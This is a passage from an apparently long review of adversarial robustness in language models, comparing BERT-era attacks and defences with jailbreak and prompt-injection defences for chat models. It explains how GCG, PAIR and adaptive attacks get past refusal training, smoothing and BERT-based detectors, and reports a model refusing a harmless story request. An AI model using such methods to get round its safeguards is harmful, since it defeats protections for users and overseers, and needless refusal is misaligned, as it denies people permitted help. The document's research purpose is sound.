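Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps small models learn from examples at all, and that once they can, robustness comes from capacity. The smallest models fit this account, because the base version scored below 70% even with the original labels. But the base and tuned versions match in robustness only at 3 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the base model tolerated noticeably more wrong labels than the tuned one.

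The results also support the claim in the paper's title less well than its conclusion suggests. In Qwen2.5, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, the largest model that could do the task tolerated fewer wrong labels than a smaller model from the same family. Zhang and colleagues explain the Qwen2.5 case by measuring capacity as the number of layers multiplied by the width of each attention head, a part of the network that lets tokens draw on one another. On this measure, the 3-billion-parameter model, with 36 layers, has more capacity than the 7-billion model, with 28. But the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models have equal capacity on the same measure, and their tolerance was 0.40 and 0.57 with four examples, and 0.51 and 0.47 with eight. Differences of this size may be partly noise, because each test had only three random repetitions.

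Ordinary accuracy explains much of the pattern. Across the 21 models, it correlated at 0.90 with the share of wrong labels each model tolerated. The 70% threshold makes such a link likely, because a model that starts at 100% can lose 30 points without falling below it, but a model that starts at 71% can lose only one.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues say they made up to half of the labels wrong, but several models have thresholds above 0.5. They also report that a simple formula relating size to the threshold fits the three smaller instruction-tuned models with an *R*² of 0.999, but the thresholds in the table above give an *R*² of about 0.77.

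The paper's mathematical argument concerns a much simpler model, with a single layer, that learns linear regression from the examples in its prompt. It derives an upper limit on the error:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + *C*₁ρ√(*d*/*m*) + *C*₂ρ²/√*n* + a small remainder

Here ρ measures how far the attacker shifts the tasks, *d* is the number of input features, *m* is the width of an attention head, *n* is the number of examples, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Making the head four times as wide halves √(*d*/*m*), so the attacker can double ρ before that term returns to its old value. The formula limits how badly a wide model can do, but it doesn't prove that a narrow one does worse. Zhang and colleagues call the experiments on real models a qualitative stress test, because wrong labels only loosely resemble the shift in the formula.

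### Llama 2 before and after instruction tuning

Llama 2 allows a more direct test of tuning, because Meta released each size as both a base model and a chat model. Zhu and colleagues, who altered the instruction but not the test items, found the chat versions generally more robust than the base versions, but Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, found them generally more vulnerable.

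Asante and colleagues mainly studied how compression affects a model's safety and reliability, but they also tested the uncompressed versions on AdvGLUE++, the altered texts prepared on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, with averages calculated from their results.

| Model | Film reviews | Duplicate questions | Entailment (MNLI) | Average |
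|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Chat, 7 billion | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 | 24.7 |
| Base, 13 billion | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 | 21.0 |
| Chat, 13 billion | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 35.2 |

The chat model lost more than the base model in five of the six comparisons.

The two studies needn't conflict, because they altered different parts of the prompt. Instruction tuning should help a model cope with a badly worded instruction, but it gives less direct practice with a film review that has had its important words replaced.

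The two studies also measured the damage differently. Zhu and colleagues report the share of the score lost, while Asante and colleagues report the points lost. This difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement. For the base model to have lost the larger share in any of the five comparisons, its accuracy on the original texts would have to have been below chance, which could happen only if it gave many unusable answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model's duplicate questions, for example, its accuracy would have to have been under 29%.

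A more likely problem is that the base models had little accuracy to lose. The 7-billion-parameter base model lost 0.1 points on film reviews, which could be because it was unusually robust or because it couldn't do the task with that prompt.

Other results in the paper make the second explanation more plausible. After heavy compression by one method, the 13-billion base model scored slightly higher on altered film reviews than on the originals. Asante and colleagues take such results as evidence that compression can improve robustness, and offer a mathematical reason why it might. But compression also made the model much worse at moral judgements, and a model too damaged to classify reviews would also show little or no drop. Further training on mathematics reduced the 13-billion base model's drop on duplicate questions from 37.5 points to 6.8, but increased the 7-billion model's drop on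 film reviews from 0.1 to 34.5. Learning mathematics has no obvious connection to either kind of word swap, so some of these differences probably come from changes in how well the models did the tasks.

AdvGLUE++ may also put chat models at a disadvantage. The texts that fooled Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, all instruction-tuned descendants of the original LLaMA, may exploit weaknesses that Llama 2 Chat is more likely to share than its base version. Any wrong labels would add to the gap, because they lower an accurate model's score but not the score of a model that guesses.

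Asante and colleagues suggest that chat models are more vulnerable because they have learned to follow instructions, including the attacker's. This could explain the paper's jailbreak results, in which the prompt tells the model to act immorally, but not the results on AdvGLUE++, where the attack swaps in a synonym and adds no instruction.

Zhu and colleagues' finding is therefore easier to accept, at least for altered instructions, than the claim that tuning makes a model more vulnerable to altered texts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because the chat versions of Llama 2 also had preference training. A better test would use TextFooler to generate new attacks against the base model, an instruction-tuned version and the full chat model, after checking that all three could do the task.

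The studies also disagree about size. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models, up to 70 billion weights, were typically more robust to altered instructions, with some exceptions. In Asante and colleagues' results, models with 13 billion weights lost more accuracy than those with 7 billion in five of six comparisons. Again, the larger models may simply have started with more to lose. Differences between model families can also matter more than size. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Flan-T5-large, with only 0.8 billion weights, withstood altered instructions better than some much larger models. They think its broad training on instructions may be the reason.

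### Longer reasoning

Some newer chat models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they do more computation for each question with the same weights. BERT has no equivalent, because it passes every text through the same layers once. Howe and colleagues cite an OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025), as suggesting that this extra computation can reliably improve robustness. Howe and colleagues didn't test this themselves, since their classifiers output a label without writing anything first. Zhu and colleagues also left out prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

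Longer reasoning should help more against some attacks than others. A model that rereads a film review may notice that the last ten tokens are gibberish and ignore them, or work out that "netw0rk" means "network". But more reasoning can't recover a word that an attacker has replaced with a plausible alternative. It could even make a model less robust, because an altered phrase that misleads the model early on may affect every later step that builds on the mistake.

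Reasoning also increases the computation an attack needs, which can look like robustness. Howe and colleagues estimate that the computation per query grows with the number of tokens the model processes. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has one. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each query takes about six times as much computation, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computation gets a sixth as many attempts. The attacker's success rate would fall even if each attempt were as likely to work as before. Researchers would therefore need to report results for equal numbers of attempts as well as for equal computation.

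Gradient-based attacks such as GCG are also harder to use on reasoning models. GCG searches for text that makes a chosen opening to the response more likely, but a reasoning model gives its final answer after a long passage that the attacker can't predict and that may differ each time. If GCG fails, the reasoning may have helped the model resist the added text, or the search may have optimized for the wrong output. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give one model several reasoning budgets, adapt the attack to each, and check whether strings that fail at the longest budget work when the model has to answer immediately.

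## Do defences developed on BERT protect chat models?

Adapted versions of BERT defences give chat models some protection, but most of the evidence comes from standard attacks that were not redesigned to get around them. Training on perturbed vectors did little to protect BERT against word swaps, yet it has made open chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights much harder to jailbreak with standard methods. The strongest guarantee available for BERT covers only a fixed list of synonyms, and it is hard even to state for open-ended answers. When researchers tailored attacks to twelve other published defences for chat models, most of the defences failed.

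### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training combines two searches. An inner search looks for the change to each training text that raises the model's error the most, and an outer search adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed texts:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*f*(*X* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights of the model *f*, *X* for the vectors of the text's tokens, *δ* for the change, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss. The limit *ε* keeps the change small.

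With real words, the inner search would mean running an attack like TextFooler on every text throughout training. Jin and colleagues reduced the computation by preparing the altered texts in advance, but this helped BERT only a little. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) add in *FreeLB* that, without human checks, it is unclear which word swaps preserve the correct label. They instead alter the token vectors (embeddings), assuming that a small enough shift doesn't change the meaning.

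Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find a harmful shift. It takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls the vector back whenever the total shift exceeds *ε*. In an invented example, "good" has the vector (2.0, 0.5), the gradient is (−0.12, 0.12) and *ε* is 0.1. One step of length 0.1 moves the vector to about (1.93, 0.57). No word has that vector, but the model can still process it, and training teaches the model to give the same answer as it did before the shift.

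PGD trains the model only on the final shift. FreeLB also trains on the intermediate shifts, averaging the weight updates from all the steps with almost no extra computation. Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, and it raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. This gain is unusual, since adversarial training tends to lower the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers.

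Zhu and colleagues call their inner search strictly stronger than one limited to real words, because it can move a vector in directions that no word swap could. But it can't move the vector as far as a word swap can. If "decent" has the vector (1.2, 0.7), it lies 0.82 away from "good", well outside a limit of 0.1. A model could therefore keep its answer under every permitted shift and still change it when an attacker swaps the two words.

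### The 2025 benchmark

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared these defences with several that change the training loss instead of the inputs. The table gives their results for BERT-base on the film reviews in SST-2. The training times are for RoBERTa-base on the same reviews and are relative to training without a defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Training time |
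|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 2.6 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 1.1 |
| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 1.1 |

PGD and FreeLB gained only about 2 points against TextFooler and made training considerably slower. The extra training time still deters developers. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry, describes dropping FreeLB when its team moved to a larger encoder, because a method that needed less computation gave the same benefit.

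TTSO, or training-time temperature scaling, appears to be far better than either. During training, TTSO divides the classifier's label scores *l* by a temperature *T* before converting them into probabilities:

*P*(label *c*) = exp(*l*_c / *T*) / the sum of exp(*l*_i / *T*) over all labels *i*

With *T* = 10, the probabilities are closer together, so the model learns to push the scores about ten times further apart to compensate. TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant, which raises the temperature slightly when the model is uncertain. With their settings and two labels, *T* only varies between 10 and about 10.35, so TTSO++'s small lead over TTSO may be due to chance.

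### When a defence only hides the signal

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduces TTSO and explains why such a result can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has pushed the scores for "positive" and "negative" 39 apart, and that deleting "delights" reduces the gap to 30. Without the division by *T*, the probability of "positive" is so close to 1 in both cases that it rounds to the same number at ordinary computer precision. TextFooler therefore can't detect that "delights" matters. Damaging edits may still exist, but the attack lacks the signal it needs to find them.

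An attacker can restore the signal by dividing the scores by a temperature chosen to make the probabilities realistic again. The attacker then searches for edits using the corrected probabilities and submits the resulting texts to the original model. Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, using short film reviews:

| Model | Accuracy under ordinary TextFooler | Accuracy after correcting the probabilities |
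|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – |
| The same model with artificially extreme probabilities | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT, an adversarial training method | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| Trained at a temperature of 200 | 56.6% | 26.8% |

The second row shows this most clearly, because making the probabilities extreme tripled the accuracy under attack without changing any text's label. High-temperature training did help, but much less than the ordinary test suggested, and not on every task. On one set of news topics, a temperature of 20 lowered the corrected accuracy from 29% to 24%.

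TTSO's 41.63% is therefore probably too high. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler with its default settings, which don't correct the probabilities. Their results can be compared more closely with those of Raina and colleagues on one collection of short film reviews, where both studies trained BERT at a temperature of 10. Wang and Lin report that accuracy under TextFooler rose from 4% to 35%. With the correction, Raina and colleagues found a rise from 21% to 26%. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, but a gain of 5 points is the safer estimate.

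Neither study tested the defences on chat models. Wang and Lin left out generative models because Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did worse than the small encoders on the unaltered texts. Hidden signals could still be a problem for chat models used as classifiers, since attacks such as TextFooler rely on those models' label probabilities too.

### A guarantee for a fixed list of synonyms

A defence that comes with a proof avoids the problem of weak attacks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a set of permitted synonyms and tries to prove that no combination of them can change the classifier's answer. A 200-word review has far too many combinations to check, so *SAFER* uses randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of the review, replaces words at random in each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often.

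The proof depends on how little a single synonym can change this vote. The classifier draws each random replacement from a pool of words related to the original. If "good" and "decent" have mostly the same pool, then swapping them hardly changes which random copies the classifier receives. Let *q* be the largest amount by which permitted swaps could shift any label's share of the vote. The answer is certain to stay the same if

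share of the winning label − share of the runner-up − 2*q* > 0

Suppose that only three words in a review have synonyms, and that their pools overlap by at least 95%, 90% and 98%. Then *q* = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98), or about 0.16. A vote of 90% to 10% passes the test, because the gap of 0.80 is more than 2*q*, or about 0.32. A vote of 60% to 40% has a gap of only 0.20, so it fails, although the answer might still be safe. In practice, the defence estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

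On long film reviews, Ye and colleagues certified that 87.35% of a smoothed version of BERT's answers were correct and would stay correct under any permitted word swaps, even if an attacker changed every word. Ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under the TextFooler attack. The smoothed version must be at least 87.35% accurate on unaltered reviews, so smoothing lowered that accuracy by at most about 4 points.

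The share of answers that can be certified depends heavily on the size of the pools. With a smaller network, Ye and colleagues certified 66% of answers using pools of up to 20 words, 81% with up to 100 and 65% with up to 1,000. If the limit is large enough to include the whole of a small cluster of synonyms, they all share the same pool, which makes the proof easier. But very large pools also include loosely related words, and clean accuracy fell from 88% to 68% at the largest size.

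The guarantee covers only replacements from the synonym table, which requires a similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler, as Jin and colleagues describe it, accepts candidates with a similarity as low as 0.7, so some of its swaps may fall outside the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover misspellings, added words or paraphrases. If the table wrongly lists a word that reverses a review's meaning, the defence may guarantee that the classifier gives the reversed review the same label.

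Nothing in the proof depends on BERT's design, so a developer could apply it to a chat model that answers with one of two labels, though every review would then require many runs of a much larger model. Open-ended answers are harder to protect because there may be no repeated answer to count. Ten copies of a request for a summary could produce ten acceptable summaries, all worded differently. A judge could sort the responses into "refused" and "complied", but the guarantee would then cover only the judge's decision, not the quality of the answer. The proof also relies on a short list of permitted changes, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak can add any text.

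### Perturbed vectors in chat models

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, cite FreeLB and similar work on BERT as a reason to try perturbed embeddings on chat models. They kept the inner search over token vectors, with ten gradient steps and a small limit on each shift. But they replaced the objective, since a harmful request has no label to flip. If *x* is the request, *r* a refusal and *h* a harmful response, the inner search finds the *δ* that makes *h* most likely, and training then minimises

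−log *P*(*r* | *x* + *δ*) + log *P*(*h* | *x* + *δ*) − log *P*(*a* | *u*)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely. The last term, where *u* is an ordinary request and *a* is a good answer to it, discourages the model from refusing everything. A second version of the method uses a form of preference training and doesn't need the ordinary requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights and attacked them with real text. An earlier method, R2D2, runs GCG during training and needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example. Perturbing the vectors takes 20 passes, and the whole training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Perturbing the vectors also worked better on Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the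 request, succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% after R2D2. When they repeated the second version's training on one model without the perturbations, its robustness didn't improve, so the perturbations seem to matter.

PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models trained with the first version. Phi-3-mini, trained with the second, resisted every attack the researchers tried, but the main tests used only 40 harmful requests. An attack that works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 in about one test out of 20.

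All the models trained with the first version lost some ordinary performance. Knowledge tests can miss part of this loss because researchers usually run them without chat formatting. In conversation, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a request for bomb-making instructions that began "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed some of the same sensitivity to style in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests. Most of the harmful requests used in training were commands, so the models had apparently learned to treat commands as a sign of harm, the same kind of shortcut that BERT learned from word overlap in MNLI.

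In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturb vectors deeper inside the network, at four layers. They reason that these vectors represent more abstract features than the token vectors, so perturbing them during training might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. All figures below the first row are attack success rates.

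| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MMLU, a knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, but it didn't help against PAIR. Adding the perturbations lowered all three success rates further, but it also lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The last column combines perturbations of the token vectors and the deeper vectors, so it doesn't show how much the deeper ones contribute. Sheshadri and colleagues also found some prompts by hand that still got past the defence.

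It is unclear why perturbed vectors help so much more here than they helped BERT against TextFooler. Refusal may be easier to protect, because a model can learn to refuse whenever a harmful subject comes up, regardless of any gibberish that follows. A film review's label, by contrast, depends on the words that the attacker replaces, so a classifier that ignored changes to them would also misread unaltered reviews. The attacks are also very different, so the comparison can't establish whether this is the reason.

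### Random copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the chat model on all of them and combines the results. It keeps the random copies used in work on classifiers but drops the synonym table, and it needs a judge to decide whether each response is a successful jailbreak.

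SmoothLLM works because the suffixes that GCG finds are fragile. Changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cuts its success rate by more than a factor of ten, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). A survey, *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), puts GCG's success rate against SmoothLLM below 1%.

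Voting helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. Suppose the defence makes nine changed copies of the prompt, the majority decides, and each copy's result is independent. If a suffix survives the changes 10% of the time, it wins the vote about 0.1% of the time. But a jailbreak written in plain English may still be readable with a few typing errors. If it survives 60% of the time, it wins the vote 73% of the time, so voting makes that attack more successful than it would be against a single changed copy.

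Nine copies also require nine runs of the model, and random changes can spoil a harmless prompt, for example by altering a digit in a mathematics problem. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore uses changes that preserve meaning instead, and reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than other defences on three models. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge responses, and that this second model adds computation and may itself need defending.

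### Attacks adapted to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers usually test defences for chat models with attacks that are too weak, either a fixed set of old attacks or a general method such as GCG run with little compute. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using whichever methods seemed most likely to work on each. Their automated methods included gradient-based search, reinforcement learning and a genetic search guided by a language model. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

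The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The defences that failed included those that add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, screen messages with a separate detector or rely on a secret test. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

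Three of the four detectors were fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers. The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, much as TextFooler receives label probabilities. The search got past two of these three detectors more than 90% of the time and the third 71% of the time. This is direct evidence that the weakness of BERT classifiers under repeated queries can affect a chat service, although the injected instructions must also mislead the chat model. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking less sophisticated attacks.

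These tests deliberately favour the attacker, who has a lot of computation and, in some cases, access to scores that a company could hide. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in computer security, where the aim is to learn whether a defence works at all. The tests don't measure how often an ordinary user with limited attempts would succeed. Hofer and colleagues report a low average success rate against GPT-5, which suggests that some commercial models are harder to attack, but the result can't be credited to any particular defence.

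The twelve defences didn't include SmoothLLM or the methods of Xhonneux and Sheshadri and their colleagues, so the study doesn't show that these fail. Citing work on images, Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness when it searches for new attacks during training instead of reusing old ones. Both vector-based methods search for new attacks. But Nasr and colleagues add that the protection extends only to the kinds of attack used in that search, and an attacker on a real chat service types words instead of shifting vectors. A fair test would give an attacker full knowledge of the vector-based defences and a large budget, and measure how many harmless requests the defended models refuse.
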